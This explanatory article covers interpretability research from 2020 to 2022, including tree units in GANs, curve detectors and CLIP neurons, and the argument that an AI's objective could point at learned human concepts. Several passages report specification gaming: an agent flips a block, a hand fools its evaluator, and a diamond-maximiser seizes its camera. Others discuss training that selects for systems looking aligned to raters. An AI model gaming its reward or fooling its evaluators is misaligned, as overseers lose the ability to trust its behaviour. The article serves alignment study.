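# Human-interpretable concepts found inside neural networks, 2020–2022, and the argument that an AI's objective could be aimed at them

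## Background: writing values down, or pointing at a concept already learned

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on numbers adjusted during training, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. An image classifier, for example, learns to recognise trees from labelled photographs, without anyone describing what a tree looks like. An algorithm adjusts millions of numbers until the classifier labels the photographs correctly. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups of researchers looked inside trained networks and reported finding parts that corresponded to concepts people already have, such as trees, Spider-Man and the safety of the king in chess.

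Some writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend, saw in these findings another way to give a system a goal. The older approach, *value specification*, is to write a formula or set of rules that defines what the system should pursue. The alternative, *value pointing*, is to make the system's objective refer to a concept the system has already learned. The *target concept* is the one designers want the objective to refer to, such as human values or what the user intends.

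### Why writing the objective down looked hopeless

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of a "value specification problem" for superintelligent systems, and Bostrom (2014) thought the best candidate solutions might be so hard to implement that second-best ones deserved study. Much of the pessimism about specifying values goes back to a thought experiment in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007). Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you own a device that makes any outcome you can specify come true. It doesn't understand English, so you specify the outcome by her distance from the centre of the building, with greater distances being better. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each patch removes one bad route to the specified outcome but leaves others open, and the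 list of things you care about (her health, her state of mind, perhaps the family dog) keeps growing. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

Real systems behave much like the imagined ones in that argument. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 cases in which an agent met the literal objective but missed the intended one. In one, the designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over. A better formula would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the block to line up with the blue one, but a designer could easily forget one of these conditions. Krakovna and colleagues also pointed out that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would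 miss, so a small error in the objective can matter more as systems improve. Learning the reward from human judgements does not automatically help. In a grasping task, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to the human evaluator.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the problem mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a state of the world has $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. The designer lists only $J < L$ of them, so the machine maximises a *proxy*, a stand-in objective that depends only on the listed attributes. The attributes compete for limited resources. Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every unlisted attribute is at its minimum. If an unlisted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and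 use the freed resources to increase a listed attribute. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. $U$ is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. A machine that maximises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 for each and nothing for the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

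Here utility can fall only so far. The second theorem gives the condition under which it can fall indefinitely, which is that no attribute can increase or decrease without bound while utility stays above a fixed level. Maximising any fixed incomplete proxy then eventually pushes utility below any given level, however low, as long as an unlisted attribute can fall far enough. The result assumes endless optimisation, so a weak or interrupted optimiser need not do such damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that this loss can be avoided if a person revises the proxy as the world changes, or if the reward refers to the full state. Value pointing is in effect an attempt at the second approach, since it would include the unlisted attributes by referring to a concept that already covers them.

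### Diamonds, in code and by reference

Human values are a bad first example because people disagree about how to define them. Diamond looks much easier to define, so Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an explanatory article on alignment, discusses a machine whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the machine's model of the world stores each atom as an object with a type number, 6 for carbon, and a list of its neighbours. The programmer could then write a function that counts type-6 objects with exactly four type-6 neighbours.

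This works until the machine's model changes. If the machine discovers nuclear physics and starts to describe the world as protons, neutrons and electrons, its model has no type-6 objects left to count. The programmer would say that carbon was six-proton nuclei all along, but the function doesn't allow for that. Arbital adds that the function would probably fail sooner, when the machine finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds without any new physics. Often the programmer can't read the machine's model anyway. The programmer could reward camera images of diamonds instead, but then the easiest plan for the machine is to take over the camera.

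The designers could instead point at diamond by training a network on ordinary data about the world, finding whatever it uses to recognise diamonds, and making the objective depend on that. They would not have to write down any chemistry. *Convergence of abstractions*, a description of a research programme, says more generally that if a model of the world represents human values well enough, one could build a relatively simple optimiser around the model that "points" to that representation. It also calls this "far from a sufficient plan" for safe superintelligence.

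One reason for the caution is that whatever recognises diamonds in photographs will also respond to a photograph of a fake. An objective that rewards the recogniser's response therefore repeats the camera problem, with the recogniser in place of the camera. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, explains that this is hard to avoid because people care about the actual state of trees, cars and other people, which they infer from what they see. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person marks down worlds where mass graves appear in the news but doesn't notice the graves that go unreported in other worlds, so the AI may conclude that the person prefers killings to stay out of the news. A pointer therefore has to lead through the person's concept to something in the world. Nothing in the world corresponds to the concept of a ghost, but something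 plausibly does for trees, because examining one tree yields information about others, and a very different mind could notice that too.

### Units, directions and probes

A network processes its input in stages called *layers*. Each layer consists of *units*, and each unit computes a number, its *activation*, from the output of earlier layers. In image networks, a unit often produces a map of numbers, one for each patch of the picture, so its activation can be high where there is a tree and low in the sky above it. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a tree".

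In the simplest case a single unit carries the feature. Often none does, partly because of *superposition*, the storage of more features than there are units. The feature may then correspond to a *direction*, a weighted combination of units. Take an invented layer with two units, one that responds to leafy texture and one that responds to upright shapes, and weights of 0.6 and 0.8:

| Photograph | Leafy texture | Upright shape | 0.6 × first + 0.8 × second |
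|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 5 | 4 | 6.2 |
| Lawn | 5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Lamp post | 0 | 4 | 3.2 |

Neither unit alone separates the oak from both of the other photographs, but the combination does, with a cut-off at 5. A *probe* is a simple model that learns such weights from examples. Researchers give it the activations for many photographs and labels showing which ones contain trees, then check its predictions on new photographs.

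A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the rest of the network may not use it. Researchers test whether it does with a *causal intervention*, in which they change an activation and check whether the output changes as expected. In the invented layer, they could subtract enough of the tree direction from the oak's activations to lower its score from 6.2 to 0, then see whether the classifier stops outputting "tree". *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes probing as measurement and pushing activations along a direction, or *steering*, as intervention.

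Usage in the field is looser than these definitions suggest. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), "feature" can mean a single neuron, a direction, a component of a circuit, or an element found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to decompose activations into many features, few of which are active at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) requires a feature both to predict the presence of a concept and to be causally relevant to it. This distinction matters for many of the findings from 2020 to 2022, because a feature that only correlates with a concept can look identical to one the network uses until somebody intervenes on it.

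### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Why would a network trained to label pictures or predict text end up with a human concept at all? The answer that alignment writers discuss most is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divided it into three claims:

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself captures everything about it that matters "far away".
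- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence*: a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but you only need its angle of rotation to predict the rest of the gearbox. When balls bounce in a closed box, chaos destroys all information about their exact positions, but the total energy, number of balls and volume persist. "Far away" can mean distant in time or in chains of cause and effect, as well as in space. This relates to convergence because information that reaches many distant places is useful to agents with many different goals, so most of them have a reason to learn it.

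Wentworth proposed a different experiment for each claim. The test of abstractability was to simulate something realistic in detail and check whether the information that survives at a distance is low-dimensional. The test of human-compatibility was to check whether a person would recognise that information. The test of convergence was to train systems in simulated worlds whose abstractions are known, and look for those abstractions inside the trained systems. By his account, the tools for these tests did not exist in 2021.

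Wentworth gave an informal argument for natural abstractions on a 2022 podcast episode, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. A baby learns the word "apple" from one or two examples. There are so many ways to sort images into apples and non-apples that, by his rough count, learning the word by brute force would take about 2 to the power of a million labelled images. Babies must therefore start with a strong prior sense of which groupings are worth naming, and natural abstractions would explain it. The argument shows that learners need a narrow set of candidate concepts, but it is weaker on where the narrowness comes from. Babies and the adults who teach them have the same kind of brain, so a shared inborn bias would produce the same quick learning, and an artificial network might not have that bias.

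Readers of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* raised a related worry. One commented that a concept can be natural only to the extent that it depends on the thing it describes, which is plausible for "trees" but less so for "justice", which also depends on human social instincts and their long evolutionary history. Another distinguished *useful* abstractions from *unique* ones, arguing that science shows good low-dimensional summaries exist, but rival scientific schools suggest that the same phenomenon can have several, and alignment gets much easier only if there is one. Wentworth replied that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. A tribe on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but any two minds that have the concept will not have slightly different versions of it. If that is right, an approximate pointer is good enough, though this does not resolve the worry about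 "justice".

The evidence remains thin. The introductory site AISafety.info says the few available comparisons between humans, some animals and AI systems are consistent with the hypothesis. It adds that the hypothesis still lacks a good technical definition and that there are no data on generally superhuman systems. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critical review, distinguishes the broad hypothesis from Wentworth's particular mathematics of redundant information, so one could fail without the other. The *Natural abstractions* entry in the directory Shallow Review estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on the topic, and lists later related ideas such as the "Platonic representation hypothesis".

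### From findings to alignment in five steps

Wentworth argued in 2020 that alignment might come about almost by default, based partly on units in image generators that correspond to trees. The inference from such findings to an aligned system has five steps, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **The network represents a human concept.** Probes bear on this, and so do collections of the inputs that activate a unit most. Causal interventions are better evidence, with some caveats. *Position* (2026), a paper on the hidden assumptions of such experiments, notes that replacing activations supports a causal claim only if the replacement does not switch on some parallel circuit that was previously inactive.

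2. **The boundaries of the learned concept match those of the human concept, including on unusual inputs.** Accuracy on ordinary photographs is weak evidence here. One would want to test bonsai, stumps, plastic Christmas trees and paintings of trees, and above all inputs that somebody has optimised to activate the feature, since an optimiser will search for exactly those. A successful intervention does not settle the matter either. Researchers can steer a language model towards or away from refusing requests along a single direction, but as *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions, this does not show that the direction captures everything about how the model represents refusal.

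3. **Different and stronger systems will form the concept too.** This is the convergence claim, applied to systems that do not exist yet. The relevant evidence is comparison across networks, a property that *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) calls *universality*: whether the features and circuits of one model also occur in others. The networks should differ in architecture, training task and data. If they all learned from captions that people wrote in English, agreement may reflect the captions more than the world. Designers who can inspect the final system directly need this step less, but then they have no assurance in advance that the concept will be there.

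4. **The target concept is among such concepts.** A hundred well-studied units for trees and dogs are little evidence about human values. What would count is the same work on boundaries and convergence, carried out on the target concept itself. AISafety.info thinks any specific ethical theory, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, is unlikely to be a natural abstraction, and that some parts of human values, and some of the concepts they depend on, plausibly are.

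5. **Designers can locate the concept and make the system's objective depend on it.** Steering is a partial test, because it shows that a located direction influences behaviour. It is also fragile: *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the effects vary with layer, strength, prompts and architecture, and that a push can activate an unintended feature that happens to correlate with the intended one. Stronger evidence would be a system that plans, in situations its designers never tried, towards whatever the concept picks out, and that does not settle for making its own detector respond. More knowledge inside the network does not supply this. Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in 2024 to say that he had never meant that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. The complexity he described was a property of what one would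 have to get the system to want.

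## Tree units in image generators and the "alignment by default" argument

Wentworth's main example of a learned concept was the tree, and some of the best-studied tree units are in networks that generate photograph-like images. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of two competing networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the other network is trained to distinguish such pictures from real photographs. Training adjusts the generator until its pictures pass as real. Nobody labels the trees, or anything else, in the photographs.

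### How to find a tree unit

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied image generators trained on photographs of churches, kitchens, living rooms and other scenes. A layer of a generator must contain all the information about any tree in the picture, because the later layers produce the picture from that layer's output alone. The researchers asked whether a few of the layer's units account for the trees or the information is spread across all of them.

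Each unit in the layer they studied most produces a coarse map of activations. They enlarged this map to the size of the picture and applied a cut-off, so that the unit counted as either on or off at each pixel. A separate network, which had learned from images that people labelled region by region, marked the pixels that show a tree. The score for the match is the area the two have in common, divided by the area that either covers. This is the *intersection over union*, or IoU:

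$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{|\,\text{unit } u \text{ on} \,\cap\, \text{concept } c \text{ present}\,|}{|\,\text{unit } u \text{ on} \,\cup\, \text{concept } c \text{ present}\,|}$$

If a unit is on at 100 pixels, a tree covers 80, and 60 of those pixels overlap, the IoU is 60/120, or 0.5. Each unit then gets the name of the concept with the highest IoU.

One of the better matches was a unit for dining tables, with an IoU of 0.34. The tables differed in colour, material, viewpoint and clutter, so the unit was not just matching one pattern of pixels. But the threshold for a match was low. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a match if its IoU was above 0.05 and it classified at least three quarters of the pixels correctly. A "tree unit" may therefore overlap with trees only modestly, as long as it overlaps with them more than with any of the several hundred other labels. Some of the mismatch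 comes from the coarse maps and from mistakes by the labelling network, so the low scores don't show that the unit itself tracks its concept poorly.

They also checked the labels against human judgement. For one living-room generator, they asked people to describe in a word or two what each of a layer's 512 units responded to, based on the pictures that activated it most. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace". The automatic method gave 154 of those units a confident label, and most raters accepted the label for 149 of them. About three fifths of the layer had no description that people agreed on. One unit responded to the white letterbox bars at the top and bottom of some pictures, a quirk of the training photographs that the labelling network had no label for.

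### Switching the trees off

A unit that overlaps with trees may still do nothing to produce them. Bau and colleagues therefore forced chosen units to zero, or to a fixed high value at a chosen place, and let the remaining layers finish the picture. They measured the difference between the two cases, the *average causal effect*:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]$$

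Here $U$ is the set of units, $x_{\text{on}}$ and $x_{\text{off}}$ are the pictures generated with those units forced on or off, and $s_c$ marks where concept $c$ appears. Objects tended to depend on several units, and there are more than $10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 units from 512, too many to test one by one. So the researchers gave every unit a strength between 0 and 1 and tuned all the strengths together to make the effect as large as possible, with a penalty for using many units.

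As Bau and colleagues switched off more tree units in the church generator, the trees dwindled and the buildings stayed. Switching the same units on elsewhere in the image produced new trees whose appearance suited their surroundings. A related experiment shows that the choice of units matters. When the researchers switched off 20 units associated with visible glitches, people judged the resulting pictures more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time. With 20 random units, the figure was 49.9%, about chance.

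In a later paper, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues removed the 20 units with the highest tree IoU from one layer of a church generator. Over 10,000 pictures, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had stood. Bau and colleagues took this as a strong sign that the generator models the scene in more detail than it draws, including the parts of a building behind a tree. That may be right, but the later layers run after the intervention, so they could have filled the gap with wall just because there was wall on either side of it.

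The twenty units that people would call "the tree units" accounted for only about half of the tree pixels, so an objective that referred to those units would miss some trees. Bau and colleagues found the same problem with a window unit in a kitchen generator. A cut-off on this unit's activation predicted whether a picture contained a large window with 78.2% accuracy, but the generator also drew many windows while the unit was inactive.

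Doors gave the clearest test of insertion. Switching on 20 door units at a spot on a building usually produced a door of a suitable size and style, most easily where there was already a window. Switching them on in the sky or on a tree produced almost nothing, because later layers suppressed the signal. Removal also depended on the scene. In the 2018 experiments on conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only shrank. Bau and colleagues suggested that the generator had never learned to leave chairs out, since every conference room in its training data had them. A unit's effect therefore depends on the rest of the picture and on what was optional in the training data, while people's concept of a chair depends on neither.

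### The ski resort that became a bedroom

The 2020 paper also studied a classifier, which is closer to what a designer would want as a pointer because it responds to pictures from outside. The network had learned to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as airfield and ski resort, without any labels for objects, but the 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 classes of object. One unit located aeroplanes. On a separate collection of photographs, a simple cut-off on its activation distinguished aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

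The classifier used these units. The four that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. When Bau and colleagues set those four to zero, the classifier's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. With the top 20 set to zero, it fell to 53.5%, close to chance. Accuracy over all 365 scenes barely changed. When they kept only those 20 units, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. So the first of the five steps, that the network represents a human concept, has causal as well as correlational support here.

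The second step, matching boundaries, holds up much less well. Bau and colleagues ran a standard *adversarial attack*, which searches for a tiny change to a picture that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. The altered picture of a ski resort looked the same to a person, but the classifier called it a bedroom. Its units for snow, mountains, houses and trees had become less active, and its units for beds, heads and sofas had become more active in places without those objects. Across 1,000 attacked pictures, the units that changed most were the ones that mattered most for the two classes involved. An optimiser that tries to maximise a tree unit's activation runs this kind of search, so one should expect it to find pictures without trees.

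### Curve detectors and universality

*GAN Dissection* compared several closely related generators, and the claim that different networks learn the same things needs more variety than that. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI took up the question in *Zoom In*, published in March 2020. They made three claims, which they called speculative:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study them rigorously.
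2. Weights connect features into *circuits*, which researchers can also study rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

The third claim, *universality*, is the closest this research comes to Wentworth's convergence claim. A post recommending *Zoom In* to alignment readers praised all three claims as concrete enough to test and perhaps to build a field on.

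Curve detectors, units that respond to a curved edge at a particular orientation, are the standard example of universality. According to *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up article, every vision model the team had explored in detail contained them, and figures in other people's work had hinted at them since 2013. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) adds that biologists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals.

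A curve detector is also an easy feature to predict, because a network can build one out of edge detectors and almost any task with photographs benefits from knowing where the curves are. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes a stranger family of units, which respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth region on the other. Few people would have listed that among the things an image contains. Olah has since said that networks share the circuits behind features as well as the features, and gave these units as his example. If so, networks can converge on features that no one had a word for until researchers found them. That supports the claim that networks converge, but not the claim that the features they share are human-compatible.

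Researchers also disagreed about whether networks consist of meaningful features at all. *Curve Detectors* calls this disagreement crucial, and one reason for it is that some single units respond to both cats and cars.

### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (August 2020) asks whether the field might end up with an aligned AI by continuing to add data and computing power and keep whatever works. He gave this about a 10% chance.

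The argument begins with a simulation that tracks every molecule in some group of people. The simulation can predict anything those people do because of their values, so in a sense it contains their values. But nobody could use it to tell a machine what to pursue without knowing which patterns of molecules correspond to those values. Wentworth called this missing information the *embedding* of values in the model. A model can predict perfectly even if the embedding is too complicated to use in specifying a machine's goal.

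A molecular simulation of a forest contains trees but has no variable for them. Trained networks do have one, or something close to it, such as a neuron, a channel, or a direction among a few neurons. Wentworth's explanation was that a simulation can carry every detail forward, whereas a network has limited capacity and has to work with summaries. The summaries worth keeping are those that matter for predicting distant things, which is how he defines natural abstractions. He expected this to hold for the foreseeable future, but has since conceded that a system with vastly more hardware might use abstractions too large for a human brain.

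Wentworth argued that "human" is a natural abstraction in the same way as "tree", and that people have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. In both cases the property is part of the information that the abstraction carries. One objection is that evolution produced human values as a heap of makeshift rules, so there is no reason for them to have a simple summary. He replied that the inside of a tree is also a mess, yet "tree" is still a simple concept. He estimated a chance of about 70% that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple embedding of human values. Much of his remaining doubt was about how to treat properties of abstractions, as opposed to the abstractions themselves.

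The evidence from real networks is weaker than the 70% might suggest. *Alignment By Default* describes no experiment. It briefly mentions "whole classes of neural networks" with simple embeddings of trees, across various architectures and datasets, and calls them unsupervised systems trained for predictive power. This resembles the GAN findings, but a generator is trained to fool another network, which is not quite prediction. The embedding was also not trivial, since 20 units covered only about half of the tree pixels. The generators do support the more modest claim that object-like variables can form without labels. Extending that claim to values depends on the analogy with branching patterns, and Wentworth cited no network in which anyone had found values.

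In the second stage, somebody trains the system on data about what people want. Such data is always a proxy. Human ratings, for instance, reflect the raters' mistakes as well as their values. Wentworth suggested that this might not matter if the data were noisy enough. A system that already contains a simple embedding of human values can score well by using it, and the data might never provide enough evidence that a model of the rating process would score better. The system would then use human values to approximate the proxy.

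This works only if the data is good enough to make values the best available guess, but bad enough to hide the details of how people produced it. Wentworth admitted that it might be impossible to meet both conditions, and that most training objectives in use would be too poor anyway. He hoped that trial and error might find one that worked, but the main danger he saw was that it would select systems for looking aligned. He gave the second stage a 10–20% chance if the first succeeded. Multiplying by the first stage's 70% gives 7–14%, which is consistent with his overall figure of about 10%.

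Wentworth halved that figure for the long run. Even if the process worked once, he didn't expect it to be reliable for stronger systems, so people would have to ask the first aligned system to help align its successors, without knowing for sure that it was aligned. The attraction was that a successfully aligned system would pursue a basically correct model of human values, instead of an approximation whose errors might grow from one generation to the next. Wentworth also mentioned a more deliberate route, in which researchers find the embedding by inspecting the network. He thought the obstacle was that nobody knows what kind of object to look for, such as whether values would appear as a single quantity or as something more structured.

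### The later correction

Wentworth later said that nearly everyone he had talked to about the post had missed the distinction between human values and their *inputs*, the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. He was confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, but much less sure about values themselves. His 70% had covered the claim about inputs together with the natural abstraction hypothesis, and he would now give at least 85%. The post does say "a simple embedding of human values", so the misreading is understandable. But the corrected claim fits better with *The Pointers Problem*, published three months after the post, which is about the objects in people's models of the world that their values refer to.

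The correction makes the first stage more plausible and the second stage harder. Later training only has to select a concept of human values if the network already contains one, but if the network contains just the ingredients, training also has to teach it how people weigh them. So anyone who raises the 70% to 85% in the multiplication also has to re-estimate the old 10–20% for the rest.

A reviewer of the post argued that ready-made ingredients would still help a great deal, because they shorten the description of what the system has left to learn. A standard result in learning theory gives a sense of how much. Suppose a learner chooses among $|H|$ candidate rules, one of which is correct. To be wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

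$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

labelled examples. A rule that takes $b$ bits to describe is one of $2^b$ candidates, so the number of labels grows in proportion to $b$. Suppose, purely for illustration, that describing what people want takes a million bits in terms of pixels, but a thousand in terms of concepts that the network already has. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 1%, the number of labels falls from about 69 million to about 70,000.

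The reviewer added that the number never falls to zero, and that designers still need to explain how the labels relate to values. She also thought the comparison with rival alignment methods was too optimistic. Wentworth replied that he had compared the best case of each. The trouble is that the formula assumes the labels come from the rule you want the system to learn.

### Values, or what people say about values

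In practice, labels come from people, who can be mistaken, deceived or too polite to say what they think. A December 2021 review of the natural abstraction hypothesis raised this as an objection to the second stage. A system that can form a concept of human values can presumably also form a concept of what humans *say* about values. If the system is trained on human feedback, the concept of what humans say predicts that feedback better.

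A toy calculation shows how narrow the window is. Suppose raters' considered verdicts differ from their real values in 3% of cases because something bad was hidden from them. Slips of attention also flip some labels at random. The learner might adopt one of three concepts: the true values, the raters' verdicts, or an irrelevant concept that disagrees with the verdicts in 30% of cases. The table gives the expected evidence for the raters' verdicts over each alternative, measured in bits, where each bit doubles the odds.

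| Labels | Random flips | Evidence against true values | Evidence against irrelevant concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 7.6 bits | 76 bits |
| 100 | 40% | 0.35 bits | 3.5 bits |
| 100,000 | 10% | 7,600 bits | 76,000 bits |
| 100,000 | 40% | 350 bits | 3,500 bits |

A learner that favours simple explanations will stay with true values only if they take fewer bits to express than the raters' verdicts, by a margin larger than the third column shows. With 100 fairly clean labels, a margin of eight bits is probably enough. With 100,000, it would have to be thousands of bits. More noise helps, as Wentworth hoped, but it weakens the evidence against the irrelevant concept by exactly the same factor, so in this simple model it has the same effect as collecting fewer labels.

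So the scheme depends on the true concept having a large head start and on the designers stopping before the data erases it, although the field's usual remedy is more data. The problem also gets worse as systems become more capable, because a stronger system probably has a simpler internal model of the people who rate it. One commenter said that making the second stage work would amount to solving *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a system to report what it knows instead of what would satisfy a human judge. The commenter added that this "probably takes more than" suitably noisy data.

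The toy model fixes the raters' error rate at 3%, but designers could find and correct some of the mistakes. Cutting the rate to 0.3% would cut the evidence in the third column by a factor of ten. This is a real improvement, but it depends on careful feedback, so it no longer happens by default.

### Trees, cultures and the view from outside

Even a perfect signal can't select a concept the network lacks, and there are reasons to think that values are less like trees than the branching analogy suggests. The first is that people from distant cultures will point at much the same trees but may disagree about honour, privacy or what children owe their parents. Wentworth has said that this kind of argument is his main reason for doubting whether human values are a natural abstraction.

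The second is that values are hard to infer from behaviour, whereas one can learn about branching by looking at branches. The same act can come from desire, habit, fear or error, and people tell these apart partly by imagining themselves in the other person's place. An AI may lack that inside view of human motives.

There is a partial reply in one of Wentworth's own rules of thumb. To guess whether a concept is natural, he asks whether people can usually tell what you mean from a few examples, without a formal definition. Values do reasonably well on this test among people who share a background. A child who hears two or three stories about unfairness, for example, can usually recognise a fourth. But the test works worst across wide cultural gaps, and the gap between a person and an AI could be wider still. The test also relies on human learners, who already have an inside view of human values.

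Some human values presumably vary much less than honour does. Nearly everybody wants to avoid pain and cares about somebody else. These regularities are useful for predicting people almost everywhere, and they are better candidates for a simple embedding than a complete set of values. A designer could aim an AI's objective at these shared values and leave the disputed ones to people. But that objective would be incomplete, so it would face the problem of missing attributes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell described.

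Cultures differ in their concepts as well as their values. Polynesian sailors navigated with concepts that a modern sailor would struggle to follow, even though both crossed the same kind of sea. This counts against the view that each thing has a unique good abstraction. The commenter John Maxwell described a "useful" version of the view, in which a thing can have several good abstractions, but few enough that a system that learns many of them will probably learn ours too. The sailing example is compatible with this version if the sea and sky allow only a few workable schemes, and each tradition took the one that suited its instruments and aims.

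Another commenter tried to reconcile the two by suggesting that there may be one complete summary of everything about a system that matters at a distance, and that each learner acquires the parts suited to its senses and purposes. Two learners could then have different concepts without either being mistaken. But this loses most of the benefit that unique concepts would have had for alignment, because a designer works with the part that a particular network has learned, which is not guaranteed to be the part people use.

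A rough pointer to human values is enough if abstractions are unique. If they are only useful, the network may contain several concepts close to the target, such as what people want, what they approve of and what they will tolerate. Ordinary examples would hardly distinguish these, so the designer has to find cases where they differ and test the pointer on them.

### Do networks converge?

In 2020, the evidence for convergence consisted mostly of features like curves, but generators also provided a hint that better networks are more human-like. In the 2018 comparison, Bau and colleagues found that a training change that made the pictures more realistic also led units to match over 40% more types of object, part and material. However, they compared generators from only one family.

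Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola (2024) made a much broader claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposing that networks with different designs, data and training goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. To measure this, they gave a thousand pictures to a vision network and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each picture-caption pair, they listed the ten other pairs that each network represented most similarly, and counted how many appeared on both lists. Two shared pairs out of ten gives a score of 0.2. More capable language models tended to score higher against vision networks.

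The best of these scores were about 0.16, where 1 would mean complete agreement. Chance alone would give about 0.01 with a thousand items, so the networks have something in common. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or a real difference. They also listed reasons for the resemblance that have little to do with the structure of the world, including researchers' tendency to build systems that imitate people.

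Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and Morris (2025) found support for a strong version in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They used *embeddings* in another sense, to mean the lists of numbers with which a model represents a text. They trained a translator that converts one model's embeddings into another's without ever seeing the same text in both. This would be impossible if the two models' embeddings had no common shape. But all of the models had learned from human writing, so the common shape could come from the writing as much as from the world it describes.

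In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some common similarity scores rise simply because networks get wider or deeper. They corrected for this by shuffling the items to remove any true correspondence between two networks and measuring the score that remained. After the correction, most of the convergence on measures of overall structure disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbours survived, including between vision and language, but agreement about how far apart the neighbours are did not.

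To aim an AI's objective at a concept, a designer needs to know the concept's boundaries, which lists of neighbours don't show. Two networks can both place a photograph of an oak next to one of a beech but differ in whether they classify a plastic Christmas tree as a tree. The same problem applies to values, since two networks might both represent a kind act and a flattering one as close together when only one network can tell them apart.

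## Multimodal neurons in CLIP

CLIP, an OpenAI model from early 2021, learned from pictures and their captions on the internet, whereas the generators that drew trees learned from pictures alone. CLIP has units that respond to things harder to draw than a tree, including Australia, mental illness and Spider-Man.

### Learning from captions

CLIP has two halves. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into another list of the same length. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, give the score that connects a picture $I$ with a text $t$:

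$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\,M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raises each picture's score with its own caption and lowers its score with other captions, so researchers call the method *contrastive*. To classify a new picture, you write a text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and choose the class whose text scores highest with the picture.

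Suppose the training data includes a film still of Spider-Man, a child's drawing of him and a photograph of a comic book. The three pictures have few pixels in common, but their captions all mention Spider-Man. Language models tend to learn features for topics like this. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reasoned that for the two encoders' outputs to match, either the text encoder must lose its topic features or the image encoder must learn visual versions of them. Matching images to captions also requires cultural knowledge, such as recognising the sport and perhaps the player in a photograph of a stadium.

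### Spider-Man and Halle Berry

In 2005, neuroscientists using electrodes implanted in human brains described single neurons that responded to particular people. One responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and an image of her written name. Goh and colleagues compared this neuron with unit 244 in the penultimate layer of one CLIP model, which responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comics and drawings of him, and pictures of the word "spider". They also compared it with a unit in an older image classifier. That unit detects people's faces in photographs but responds little to drawings of faces or to text.

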